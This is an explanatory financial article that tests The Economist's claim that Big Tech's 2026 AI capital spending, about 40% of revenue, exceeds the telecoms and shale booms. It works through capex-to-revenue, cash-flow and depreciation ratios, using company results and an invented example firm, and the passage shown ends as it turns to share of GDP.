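# Big Tech's 2026 AI capital spending as a share of revenue, compared with earlier investment booms

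## What did the spring 2026 comparisons claim?

The industry calls Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram), Microsoft and Oracle hyperscalers because of the scale of their data centres. In 2026 they are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on new data centres and the machines inside them, mostly to train and run AI systems. Sums that large are hard to judge on their own, so commentators have compared them with large projects of the past. Two of these comparisons date from spring 2026.

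On 29 April, the day four of the five companies reported their first-quarter results, the New York Times compared their spending with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft ("the four" from here on) had spent $130.65 billion on long-lived assets in three months, more than three times the Manhattan Project's inflation-adjusted cost. Roytburg (2026), in *Google and Amazon's biggest profit driver last quarter was their Anthropic stakes*, made the same comparison a day later, as did Tech Brew's *Big tech's AI spending problem is getting bigger*, which credited the Times and added that the total was 71% higher than a year before.

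The second comparison appeared on 13 May in Schumpeter, the business column of The Economist. The columnist included Oracle, put the five companies' capital spending at $800 billion, and calculated that this was about 40% of their revenue. By that measure, the AI buildout would surpass the oil industry's spending in the shale boom of the 2010s and the telecoms industry's in the dot-com bubble of the late 1990s.

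The Times compared the amounts spent, while The Economist compared spending as a share of sales, which accounts for some industries being much bigger than others.

### The accounting terms

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on assets that last for years, such as buildings, servers and chips. Revenue is what the company takes in from sales. The Economist's 40% figure is a capex-to-revenue ratio, which is capex divided by revenue over the same period. Operating cash flow is the cash a business generates from its operations before paying for capex, and free cash flow is what remains after capex.

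Because of depreciation, capital spending reduces profit more slowly than it reduces cash. Accountants spread the price of a server over its assumed useful life instead of subtracting it all from profit in the year of purchase, so a $60,000 machine with a six-year life lowers profit by $10,000 a year.

Larch Computing is an invented firm that rents servers to businesses. This example ignores tax and interest. In an ordinary year, Larch takes in $100 million, pays $60 million for wages, electricity and other running costs, and spends $10 million replacing worn-out servers. It has done this for years, so its depreciation is also $10 million. Then customers ask for more, so Larch replaces its old servers as usual and buys another $60 million worth, all with six-year lives.

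| Larch Computing, $ million | Year 1 | Year 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 100 | 125 |
| Running costs | 60 | 70 |
| Operating cash flow | 40 | 55 |
| Capex | 10 | 70 |
| Free cash flow | 30 | −15 |
| Depreciation | 10 | 20 |
| Profit (operating cash flow minus depreciation) | 30 | 35 |
| Capex-to-revenue ratio | 10% | 56% |

Profit rises by $5 million in the same year that free cash flow falls by $45 million. Larch has already paid for the extra servers in full, but it spreads their cost over six years when calculating profit, and has deducted only the first $10 million. It will deduct the other $50 million at $10 million a year, whether or not the customers stay. If they leave, and revenue and running costs return to their old levels, profit drops to $20 million, a third below its original level.

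Alphabet's third quarter of 2026 looked much like Larch's second year. Rijo (2026) reports in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that operating income, the profit from running the business, rose 30% to $40.6 billion. Capex more than doubled to $51.4 billion, and free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion. Depreciation, at $8.4 billion, was less than a sixth of capex. Operating cash flow fell from $48.4 billion a year earlier to $42.3 billion, partly because Alphabet was building up inventory, including for the AI chip systems it now sells, and this also reduced free cash flow. Even if operating cash flow had held steady, capex would have exceeded it by about $3 billion.

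Net income, the figure headlines usually quote, is a poorer guide to how the business is doing because it includes changes in the value of shares a company holds in other companies. Alphabet's net income rose 81% to $62.6 billion in the first quarter. Roytburg reported that about $28.7 billion of that came from increases in the recorded value of its stakes in private companies, mainly the AI developer Anthropic, and brought in no cash. In the third quarter, the value of its shareholdings fell, and net income fell even as operating income rose.

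### The spending plans

Large companies usually give investors a forecast of the year's capex, called guidance, and revise it with each set of results. At the start of 2026, the four companies planned to spend a total of more than $630 billion, according to a February report in Fortune (2026). The table tracks their plans through the year. Its January, July and October columns come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of the four companies' spending.

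| 2026 capex plans, $ billion | January | April | July | October |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 200 | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 180–190 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 125–145 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140+ (estimate) | 190 | 175 | 170 |
| The four | 630+ | 695–725 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Adding the top of each range in the April column gives $725 billion, the figure the Financial Times published. That was 77% more than the $410 billion of 2025, as relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion*. Adding the bottom of each range gives $695 billion, which may be why other reports that week said "nearly $700 billion". The Economist's $800 billion also includes Oracle, so it is not directly comparable.

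Some of April's increase bought no extra computing power. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told analysts that about $25 billion of the $190 billion reflected higher component prices. Meta also blamed component prices, especially for memory chips. Alphabet's $5 billion increase had a different cause. Its chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, said on Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) that the new range included investment related to Intersect, which Alphabet had finished buying in March.

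By October the combined plan had barely changed, although Amazon had added $20 billion since April, Alphabet had added $15 billion and Microsoft had cut $20 billion. Fitzgerald attributed the last $5 billion of Microsoft's cut to outside suppliers delivering capacity late, so at least that part does not signal weaker demand. He counted more than $210 billion of capex by the four companies in the third quarter, about 60% more than in the quarter the Times had compared with the Manhattan Project. Their total for the first nine months was over $515 billion, and they need to spend roughly another $205–225 billion by the end of December to meet their plans.

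These totals mix slightly different measures. Microsoft includes finance leases, long rental contracts that accountants treat much like purchases, and records their full value when the lease begins. Amazon's $220 billion is a forecast of cash spending. The two measures can differ by several billion dollars in a quarter. For July to September, Microsoft reported capex of $45.2 billion but paid $39.4 billion in cash for property and equipment, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*. Careful counts of the same quarter can therefore disagree, though the differences are small compared with the growth from one year to the next.

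The growth has used up most of the four companies' spare cash. Their combined free cash flow over the twelve months to September was $62 billion, down 70% from a year earlier, and only Microsoft's was positive in the third quarter, by Fitzgerald's count. Chittum (2026) noted in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Amazon's free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion over the year.

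The companies have so far given no dollar figures for 2027. With its third-quarter results, Amazon said it expected to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026, and Alphabet repeated that its capex would "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely for the four. Gerut (2026) reports in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* that Melissa Otto, an analyst at S&P Global, expects $1.2 trillion for technology infrastructure overall, after $790 billion in 2026. Both forecasts come from outside the companies, whose own plans for 2026 changed by tens of billions of dollars within a few months.

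### What the money buys

Most of the capital spending goes on computing equipment, chiefly graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform very many calculations in parallel. One from Nvidia, the leading supplier, can cost up to $40,000 (Goldman, 2026, *Big Tech will spend nearly $700 billion on AI this year*). Companies buy GPUs in servers of eight, with each server costing hundreds of thousands of dollars, and link thousands or even hundreds of thousands of GPUs into clusters that can cost billions. The links are also a large expense, because the chips must exchange data constantly, which requires specialised switches and fibre-optic cable. The rest of the money pays for buildings, power and cooling. A large site can use as much electricity as a small city.

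These assets have very different lifespans. Alphabet said in October that about 65% of its third-quarter investment in technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years. The other 35% went on data centres, whose parts last between seven and 40 years. The share of Microsoft's investment going to short-lived assets, mainly GPUs and ordinary processors, rose from about two-thirds in the first quarter to about three-quarters in the third. Most of what the two companies bought in 2026 will therefore need replacing by the early 2030s to maintain capacity, while the buildings could serve several generations of chips.

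Capex covers everything long-lived that a company buys, so it includes more than AI spending. Amazon, for example, also has a vast retail business to equip. In the third quarter, its cloud-computing arm, Amazon Web Services, accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in capex, about two-thirds, according to Fitzgerald's figures. Even that sum includes computing unrelated to AI. Capex also rises when memory chips become more expensive, even if companies get no more computing for the money. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX*, the first-quarter edition of Fitzgerald's tally, made this point about all four companies.

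### Three meanings of "too much"

Comparisons with past booms usually imply that the companies are spending too much. People who say so may have quite different complaints.

One is idle capacity, meaning servers with no work to do or buildings with no servers in them. The investors and analysts in Goldman's account fear this when they warn of infrastructure running too far ahead of demand. The companies report a shortage of capacity. "We still have demand that exceeds supply," Hood said in October.

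The second complaint is that the investment may not pay off, even during a shortage. Larch's extra $60 million of servers brought in $25 million a year of new revenue and added $10 million a year of running costs, leaving $15 million. Over six years that comes to $90 million, a return of roughly 13% a year. If competitors also expand, the price of renting a server could fall until the new machines bring in only $10 million a year after running costs. Larch would then only get its $60 million back over six years, even with every machine busy, and its investors would have done better with a savings account. The same thing happens if the price holds but the machines become obsolete after four years instead of six. Overbuilding, in this sense, means investing in more capacity than can earn back its cost plus a fair return for investors. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert Financial,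 had returns in mind when he wrote to clients that he wanted to know "whether the monetization engine is actually firing", as quoted in Axios' *AI's $1 trillion risk keeps growing* (2026).

The third complaint is that the spending wastes society's resources, but investors' losses can be a misleading measure of that waste. When the rental price fell, Larch lost $5 million a year, but its customers saved the same amount and the servers did just as much useful work as before. Society loses when the steel, electricity and engineers' time would have produced something more valuable elsewhere. This can happen even while investors do well, for instance if two companies each spend billions to win customers from the other and one of them succeeds. Investors can also lose everything without society losing, if what they built stays in use for decades under new owners who bought it cheaply.

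## Is 40% of revenue really more than in earlier booms?

The Economist's claim combines a calculation about 2026 with a ranking of three booms. Anyone can repeat the calculation, because all five companies publish their results. The ranking is harder to check, because the telecoms and shale booms involved very different kinds of firms and the ranking depends on which ones are counted.

### Rebuilding the 40%

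If $800 billion is 40% of revenue, revenue must be about $2 trillion. Both numbers hold up.

In May, the four companies' plans came to $695–725 billion, which leaves $75–105 billion for Oracle, a database company that now also rents out computing power on a large scale. That allowance was reasonable, since Oracle forecast in September that its capex would be $90–95 billion in the fiscal year ending in May 2027, as reported by 龙 in *甲骨文电话会*, a Chinese account of the company's earnings call. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* reached a similar total. It found that the five companies' capex had grown by about 70% a year since GPT-4 came out in 2023 and would reach $770 billion in 2026 if the trend continued.

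None of the five companies has reported full-year revenue for 2026 yet, but the third quarter gives a good estimate. Amazon (2026) reported revenue of $201.9 billion and Meta (2026) reported $64.6 billion. Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026) puts Microsoft's revenue at $92.3 billion, and its *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) puts Alphabet's at $127.6 billion. Oracle's quarter runs from June to August, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026) puts its revenue at $19.3 billion. The total is $506 billion, which multiplied by four is $2.02 trillion a year.

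Multiplying one quarter's revenue by four is a crude way to estimate a year's, but it comes close for Meta. Meta's revenue for the first nine months was $181.7 billion, as 杨 (2026) reports in *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元*, and the company expects another $73–76 billion in the fourth quarter. That makes $255–258 billion for the year, compared with $258 billion from multiplying the third quarter by four. The method is less reliable for Amazon because Christmas shopping raises its fourth-quarter revenue, which it expects to be $240–247 billion, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). Still, a $30 billion error in Amazon's annual revenue would change the ratio for the five companies by only about half a percentage point.

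The table compares these revenue estimates with the capex plans from October. The Oracle figures are the company's own forecasts for the year to May 2027, which include revenue of at least $90 billion.

| $ billion | Capex plan for 2026 | Estimated revenue | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 220 | 808 | 27% |
| Alphabet | 195–205 | 510 | 38–40% |
| Meta | 135–145 | 255–258 | 52–57% |
| Microsoft | 170 | 369 | 46% |
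| Oracle (year to May 2027) | 90–95 | 90 | 100–106% |
| The five | 810–835 | about 2,030 | 40–41% |

The columnist's 40% was right in May and still is on the latest plans, but Alphabet is the only company close to it. Amazon, with about two-fifths of the group's revenue, pulls the average down a long way. Oracle plans to spend about as much as it takes in, but it affects the average much less because it has only 4% of the group's revenue.

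The figure for the third quarter alone is higher. The next table uses Fitzgerald's capex counts for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. The year-earlier ratios come from growth rates that the companies and the press reported. 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026) gives a 30% rise in Microsoft's capex, and 凤凰网科技's *甲骨文云收入大涨62%，资本开支激增至285亿美元* (2026) gives a rise from $8.5 billion to $28.5 billion for Oracle.

| Third quarter of 2026, $ billion | Capex | Revenue | Ratio | Ratio a year earlier |
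| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 78.7 | 201.9 | 39% | 20% |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | 127.6 | 40% | 23% |
| Meta | 34.9 | 64.6 | 54% | 38% |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | 92.3 | 49% | 45% |
| Oracle (June–August) | 28.5 | 19.3 | 147% | 57% |
| The five | 238.7 | 505.7 | 47% | 29% |

The 47% figure is not representative of the full year. Much of the difference comes from Amazon, which had an unusually heavy quarter. By Fitzgerald's count, it spent $179 billion in nine months, so its plan of $220 billion would leave only $41 billion for the fourth quarter, when its revenue is highest. The true remainder is probably somewhat larger, because his count includes finance leases and the plan does not. The ratio was also lower in the spring. Chen (2026), in *Hyperscale capex dollar is buying less Nvidia*, counted $181.5 billion of spending on property and equipment in the June quarter by the five largest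 cloud operators, apparently the same five companies. That would be 36% of revenue if revenue were the same as in the third quarter.

### How the answer changes with the method

Amazon's retail business, which brings in most of its revenue, adds a great deal to the group's revenue but little to the money available for data centres. When Amazon sells a $500 television from its own stock, it books the whole $500 as revenue, even though most of that goes to the manufacturer. An advertising business like Meta keeps far more of each dollar it takes in. For the four companies other than Amazon, capital spending was 53% of revenue in the third quarter and is about 50% on full-year plans.

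| Third quarter of 2026, $ billion | Capex | Revenue | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All five | 239 | 506 | 47% |
| Without Oracle | 210 | 486 | 43% |
| Without Amazon | 160 | 304 | 53% |
| Without Amazon and Oracle | 131 | 284 | 46% |
| All five, with Microsoft's cash spending in place of its reported capex | 233 | 506 | 46% |
| Without Meta, all cloud revenue | 204 | 152 | 134% |
| Without Meta, narrower cloud revenue | 204 | 117 | 174% |

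Finance leases matter less, although the companies treat them differently. Microsoft records a lease's full value at the start, while Meta counts only the principal it repays during the quarter (Xinhua, *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct*, 2026). Counting only cash paid for property and equipment lowers Microsoft's third-quarter ratio from 49% to 43%, but lowers the ratio for the five companies together by just one point. D'Innocenzio's *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period* (2026) gives Amazon's 2025 capex as $128 billion. Fitzgerald, who adds finance leases, gives $134.7 billion, about 5% more. Epoch AI uses regulatory filings to add new finance leases to cash spending for all five companies. On that basis, the group spent nearly $500 billion in 2025.

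Leases also explain most of the $20 billion that Microsoft has cut from its planned 2026 capex since April. In July, the company extended the assumed useful life of its data centres from 15 years to 25. Under American accounting rules, one test for a finance lease is whether it covers most of the asset's remaining life. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year life, so it may now count as an operating lease, which companies leave out of capex. Microsoft said this would reduce its reported capex for 2026 by about $15 billion, but as Fitzgerald pointed out, its actual spending did not change. Late deliveries explain the other $5 billion, so none of the cut is evidence of weaker demand. Adding the $15 billion back would raise Microsoft's ratio for the year from 46% to 50%, and the ratio for the five companies by less than a percentage point.

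Fiscal years are another possible source of error, since Microsoft's ends in June and Oracle's in May. The quarterly table mostly avoids the problem because Microsoft's fiscal quarters match calendar quarters and Oracle's are off by only a month. The mismatch matters more for annual figures. Microsoft's revenue is growing by 19% a year, so its revenue for calendar 2026 will be roughly 9% higher than for the fiscal year that ended in June. Dividing its calendar-year capex by its fiscal-year revenue would give 50% instead of 46%. Oracle's capex is rising so fast that its calendar-year total could be well below its plan for the fiscal year, but every $10 billion of difference moves the group's ratio by only half a point.

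The choice of denominator has a much larger effect. Some analysts would compare the spending with cloud revenue, because Facebook's advertisers and Amazon's shoppers are not paying to rent servers. Meta has no established cloud business, so the last two rows of the table leave it out. The other four had cloud revenue of $152 billion in the third quarter: $46.0 billion at Amazon Web Services (AWS), $30.7 billion at Google Cloud, $63.9 billion at Microsoft and $11.6 billion at Oracle. Microsoft's and Oracle's figures include a lot of online software. Counting only Azure, Microsoft's computing platform, and Oracle's cloud infrastructure reduces the total to $117 billion. The four companies' capex was 134% of the larger total and 174% of the smaller one.

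Those percentages are too high because they compare the spending of whole companies with the revenue of one division. Alphabet's servers also run its search engine, and Amazon's $220 billion includes robots and satellites. AWS allows a fairer comparison because it has its own capex figure. Fitzgerald puts its third-quarter capex at $51.1 billion, but he also says it was up 18% from the second quarter and made up over 73% of Amazon's total, which both imply about $57 billion. AWS therefore spent between 111% and 125% of its revenue. Its spending can exceed its revenue because it buys servers before it makes the sales they are for. Amazon expects AWS's revenue to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which would nearly double it, and most of the servers it is buying now are for those later sales.

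Total company capex divided by total company revenue is the fairest starting point for a comparison with earlier booms, because older figures are rarely detailed enough for a narrower measure. That ratio is 40–41% for 2026, and 47% in the third quarter.

### Telecoms at the peak

*From Capital-Light to Capital-Hungry*, an Idea Distillery newsletter article about the AI buildout, gives the lowest estimate for the telecoms boom. It puts telecoms companies' routine spending on plant and equipment in the late 1990s at 20–22% of sales, but cites no source. If that were the peak, the five tech companies would be spending about twice as large a share of revenue as telecoms companies did, and The Economist's ranking would hold.

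The 20–22% figure is unlikely to have been the peak. The same article puts total telecoms investment from 1996 to 2000 at more than $500 billion. If that was 20–22% of sales, the companies must have averaged $455–500 billion a year in revenue. But the US regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), put American telecoms revenue at a little under $300 billion even in 2000, the peak year. Either the $500 billion includes many businesses that the FCC did not count, or the 20–22% is not a figure for the boom.

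The article's growth rates also suggest that 20–22% was the ratio at the start of the boom, not throughout it. It reports that capex grew by an average of 28% a year and revenue by 10%. At those rates, the ratio of capex to revenue would have grown by about 16% a year, or by a factor of 1.8 over four years. A company that began at 20–22% in 1996 would have reached 37–40% by 2000.

*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) cites capex figures from a 2004 study by Doms that allow a more direct estimate. Publicly traded US telecoms service companies spent $47 billion in 1995, $121 billion in 2000 and $49 billion in 2002. Dividing the $121 billion by the FCC's revenue figure gives about 41%, the same as the AI companies' ratio for 2026.

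The two numbers don't cover exactly the same businesses. The capex is for listed companies, some of which were also building cable television systems or networks abroad, while the FCC's revenue is for telecoms services sold within the United States by both listed and unlisted carriers. If a tenth of the $121 billion went on businesses outside the FCC's count, the ratio would fall to about 37%. Including unlisted carriers' spending would push it back up. Marciniak warns that comparing incompatible measures can make AI investment look more exceptional than it is. Comparing 40% for the AI companies with 20–22% for telecoms has this effect, because it makes today's spending look twice as intense when the best available estimate for telecoms in 2000 is between 37% and 41%.

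On full-year figures, the two booms are about level. The five companies are clearly ahead only if one uses their third-quarter figure or leaves out Amazon. Using the third quarter slightly favours the AI boom, because it compares one quarter with a full year.

### Oil companies and shale drillers

The choice of companies matters even more for oil. ExxonMobil, the largest American oil company, reported capital and exploration spending of about $42 billion in 2013, near the height of the shale boom, which was about 10% of its $438 billion in revenue. Like Amazon, ExxonMobil gets much of its revenue from activities that need little capital, in its case buying crude oil from other producers, refining it and selling the fuel. Companies like this account for most of the oil industry's sales, so any average for the whole industry will be far below 40%.

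Two leading companies in the shale boom that only drilled for oil and gas spent a larger share of revenue than The Economist's 40%. EOG Resources, one of the biggest and most profitable shale producers, spent about $8 billion in 2014, or roughly 45% of its revenue of about $18 billion. Continental Resources, which led the drilling in North Dakota, spent roughly as much as its entire revenue that year. Output from a shale well falls steeply within its first year or two, so a driller has to keep paying for new wells to maintain production. Two companies are not a representative sample of shale drillers.

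Changes in the price of oil also make the ratio hard to interpret. If the price halves, a driller with $100 million of revenue and $50 million of capex would see its revenue drop to $50 million. Even if it cut capex to $40 million, its ratio would rise from 50% to 80%. The oil industry's ratio can therefore peak just after a boom has ended, when companies are already spending less. The AI companies' revenue has been growing, so their ratio has risen only because their spending has grown faster.

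Verdad Advisers' *Capex Cycles* (2025) uses whole sectors to avoid picking companies that are extreme cases. It adds up the capex and revenue of all companies listed in the United States, quarter by quarter over 30 years, and calculates a ratio for each sector. This doesn't settle The Economist's ranking, because sectors mix different kinds of business and split up the technology companies. An energy sector combines ExxonMobil's refineries with Continental's wells. The standard industry classification puts Alphabet and Meta in communication services with the phone companies, and Amazon in a sector with other retailers. The ratio for communication services would therefore show the telecoms boom and part of the AI boom as two peaks in the same sector.

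| Company or group | Capex-to-revenue ratio |
| --- | --- |
| The five, 2026 plans | 40–41% |
| The five, third quarter of 2026 | 47% |
| AWS, third quarter of 2026 | 111–125% |
| Oracle, June–August 2026 | 147% |
| Telecoms companies, late 1990s (Idea Distillery) | 20–22% |
| Telecoms companies, 2000 (capex of listed firms over FCC revenue) | about 41% |
| ExxonMobil, 2013 | 10% |
| EOG Resources, 2014 | about 45% |
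| Continental Resources, 2014 | about 100% |

The Economist is right that Big Tech is spending a larger share of its revenue than the oil industry as a whole did, by a wide margin, and more than telecoms companies ordinarily did in the 1990s. The gap between Big Tech and the telecoms peak in 2000 is too small to say which was higher, and companies that specialised in shale spent a larger share than Big Tech. The shale comparison is somewhat unfair to the drillers because it compares specialists with conglomerates. AWS and Oracle are the closest equivalents among the five to a company like Continental, and both are spending a larger share of their revenue than Continental did.

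### What counts as normal

Capital spending equal to 40% of revenue would be alarming in some industries and ordinary in others, mainly because industries differ in how much equipment they need for each dollar of sales and how long that equipment lasts.

Larch Computing, the invented server company, buys extra servers for $60 million that last six years and bring in $25 million a year. Replacing them as they wear out costs $10 million a year, or 40% of that revenue. Suppose a phone company spends the same $60 million on cables that last 20 years and also bring in $25 million a year. Its replacements cost only $3 million a year, or 12% of revenue. A shop with sales of $25 million might need $5 million of shelves and tills that last ten years, so its replacements cost $500,000 a year, or 2%. If all three businesses spent 40% of revenue on equipment, the server company would only be replacing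 what wears out, the phone company would be expanding fast, and the shop would be spending 20 times what it needs for replacements.

For this reason, comparing a company with its own past is often more informative than comparing it with another industry. Verdad's analysts also allowed for differences between sectors when they tested how capex relates to later growth. They used the ratio's percentile rank, meaning the share of observations with a lower ratio, instead of the ratio itself.

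Judged by how fast capital spending has risen as a share of revenue, the AI buildout is more unusual than the level of 40% suggests. At the five companies, the ratio rose from 29% to 47% between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, an increase of about three-fifths. In telecoms, capital spending grew 2.6-fold between 1995 and 2000. If revenue grew by 10% a year, as Idea Distillery says, the ratio also rose by about three-fifths, but over five years. Even allowing for Amazon's quarter of heavy spending, the ratio has risen much faster at the AI companies.

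The increase also began before 2025. The four companies spent $155 billion in 2023, by Fitzgerald's count, and plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, nearly five times as much. Even if their revenue had grown by 25% every year, faster than Amazon's or Microsoft's is growing now, it would only have roughly doubled. Their capital spending as a share of revenue must therefore have more than doubled in three years.

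Some of this increase may be permanent, because the companies are changing what they sell. Cloud computing made up 24% of Alphabet's revenue in the third quarter, up from about 15% a year earlier, and it needs far more equipment per dollar of sales than search advertising does. As Alphabet's business becomes more like Larch's, its normal ratio of capital spending to revenue should rise towards Larch's. The companies' ratios are therefore unlikely to return to 2023 levels, even if the boom ends gently. They would still have to replace their servers about every six years, and would need customers who pay enough to cover the cost.

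## Do other measures rank the booms in the same order?

The AI boom is about level with the telecoms boom at its 2000 peak in capital spending as a share of revenue. But that ratio doesn't reflect how much of its revenue a company keeps, how long its equipment lasts or how big its industry is. So analysts also divide capital spending by operating cash flow, by depreciation, or by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year. The AI boom is ahead of telecoms on most versions of these measures. As a share of GDP, it is well behind the housing boom of the 2000s, and estimates for the railway boom vary so much that the AI boom could be larger or smaller.

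### Capex and operating cash flow

Capex divided by operating cash flow is the share of a company's incoming cash that it spends on long-lived assets. The company can pay for its investment out of what the business earns until this ratio passes 100%, when it has to draw on savings, borrow or sell new shares. The ratio for Larch Computing, the invented server company, rose from 25% in its ordinary year to 127% in the year it expanded.

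In February 2026, Ben Snider and Ryan Hammond of Goldman Sachs estimated that the hyperscalers' capex would be about 92% of their operating cash flow that year. Cingari (2026), in *AI Overdrive*, reports that this was higher than in the dot-com boom but gives no figure for that period. The estimate relied on an average capex forecast of $667 billion, which implies operating cash flow of about $725 billion. The companies have since raised their spending plans. If operating cash flow were still $725 billion, the October plans would equal 99–102% of it without Oracle and 112–115% with Oracle.

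In *Financing the AI Buildout*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) projected that the five companies' combined capex would exceed their operating cash flow in 2026 for the first time. Epoch AI extended the trends since 2023, with cash capex growing by about 70% a year and operating cash flow by about 23%, and found that capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

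The third-quarter results show that the five companies' combined capex exceeded their combined operating cash flow. By Fitzgerald's count, Microsoft was the only one of the four whose cash flow covered its capex, so the five could have broken even only if Microsoft's surplus had covered the others' shortfalls. Alphabet was short by $9.1 billion. Oracle's capex exceeded its entire revenue by $9 billion, so barring large advance payments from customers, its shortfall was at least that much. Amazon's operating cash flow averaged $42 billion a quarter over the past year, against capex of $78.7 billion in the third quarter, which suggests a shortfall of more than $30 billion. These three shortfalls add up to about $50 billion, before counting Meta's. Microsoft paid $39.4 billion for property and equipment, so to offset that total it would have needed operating cash flow of about $90 billion on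 revenue of $92.3 billion, and no company keeps that much of its sales.

Although the ratio exceeded 100% for one quarter, the four companies still had a combined $62 billion of free cash flow over the twelve months to September. Amazon collects much of its cash in the fourth quarter, and after Epoch AI adjusted for seasonality, the ratio passed 100% about a quarter later. Some companies, however, passed 100% sooner than their trends implied. Epoch AI's extrapolation had Alphabet doing so in early 2027 and Meta in the third quarter of 2027.

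Amazon's capex has risen fastest relative to its operating cash flow. Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026) gives its operating cash flow for the twelve months to September as $168.3 billion. Its capex was $210.7 billion, or 125% of that, up from 89% a year earlier. Amazon still had positive free cash flow of $1.2 billion in the twelve months to March (The Next Web, 2026). Its shares fell 7% in after-hours trading when it published the September figures, partly because investors worried about how much cash it was using, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026).

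How the AI companies compare with earlier ones again depends on which earlier companies are used. Established phone companies in the 1990s had steady cash from customers, while many of the newer carriers had hardly any and built their networks with borrowed money. Some shale drillers also had capex far above 100% of operating cash flow. Continental Resources' capex was about equal to its revenue in 2014, so it must have been well above its operating cash flow.

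The ratio measures whether a company can pay for its investment, not whether the investment is good. Larch's would have been about 127% whether its new servers went on to earn 13% a year or nothing. A quarter of weak cash flow can also raise the ratio. Rijo calculated that Alphabet's was 121% in the third quarter, but it would have been 106% using the previous year's operating cash flow.

Leases and savings also complicate the comparison. Epoch AI leaves new finance leases out of this calculation because signing one takes little cash. A company that rents its data centres therefore looks less stretched than one that buys them, even if both will be paying for years. A company with large savings can also spend more than it earns for some time without borrowing. According to S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, held cash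 worth 3.3 times their annual capex in 2021, three times the level at the dot-com peak. They have been drawing down that cash since, partly to pay for the AI buildout.

### Capex and depreciation

Depreciation is roughly what a company would have to spend each year to replace what wears out. If capex equals depreciation, the company is not expanding, and if capex is three times depreciation, it is expanding quickly. Larch's ratio of capex to depreciation rose from 1 to 3.5 when it bought its extra servers.

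Unlike the ratio of capex to revenue, the ratio of capex to depreciation allows for differences between industries. Larch, the phone company and the shop in the earlier example all spent 40% of revenue on capex, but their ratios to depreciation would be 1, 3.3 and 20.

S&P Global finds that investment relative to depreciation has passed its peaks in earlier cycles, including those in the dot-com era and around the 2008 financial crisis. Alphabet's capital spending was 6.1 times its depreciation in the third quarter of 2026.

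However, the ratio also depends on how long the assets last. In a growing company, most of the equipment now being written off dates from years when spending was lower. The longer its life, the further back those years go, and the lower depreciation is compared with current spending. If a company's capex grows at a steady rate *g* and its assets last *n* years, the ratio settles at

*n* ÷ [1 + 1/(1+*g*) + 1/(1+*g*)² + … + 1/(1+*g*)ⁿ⁻¹]

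The table applies this formula to Epoch AI's growth rate of 70% a year for the five companies and Idea Distillery's rate of 28% for telecoms in the late 1990s.

| Yearly growth in capex | Ratio with six-year assets | Ratio with 20-year assets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 28% | 1.7 | 4.4 |
| 70% | 2.6 | 8.2 |

A company laying 20-year cables in the 1990s could therefore reach a higher ratio than a company buying six-year servers today, even if its spending was growing less than half as fast. Most of the money in the AI boom goes on short-lived equipment, which makes the ratio's rise past its earlier peaks more striking. Alphabet's ratio is higher than any in the six-year column because its capex more than doubled in a year, its buildings last longer than its servers, and a half-built data centre adds to capex but not to depreciation, which starts only once an asset is in use.

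Companies also choose the useful lives of their assets, within limits. Microsoft's switch from 15 years to 25 for its data centres cuts the yearly depreciation on a new $15 billion building from $1 billion to $600 million, which raises its ratio even if its spending stays the same.

S&P Global fits the measure into a cycle with four phases. In the build phase, companies invest more because new equipment earns good returns. In the stretch phase, they keep going even as central banks raise interest rates. In the overshoot phase, the next investment no longer earns more than it costs to finance. In the digest phase, companies cut back while they absorb what they have bought.

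A high ratio of capex to depreciation doesn't show which of the first three phases the AI boom is in, because capex can be far above depreciation in all of them. Suppose Larch had borrowed at 8% to buy its servers. The purchase would belong to a healthy build phase if the servers returned 13% a year and to an overshoot if they returned nothing, but Larch's capex would be 3.5 times its depreciation in both cases. The phases differ in the return on the newest equipment, which the companies do not publish.

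S&P Global concluded in September that investment is at a historic extreme but lacks the fragile financing of the dot-com boom. That was before third-quarter results showed how far spending had outrun cash flow. S&P Global also points out how few companies are involved. The five accounted for 13% of S&P 500 capex in 2020 and 30% in 2025, and analysts expect 52% by 2028. If two or three of them changed their plans, total capex for large American companies would visibly change.

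### Share of GDP

Investment as a share of GDP shows how much of an economy's output goes into one kind of asset, and so how much the economy depends on that spending continuing. Estimates for AI range from under 1% to more than 3.5%.

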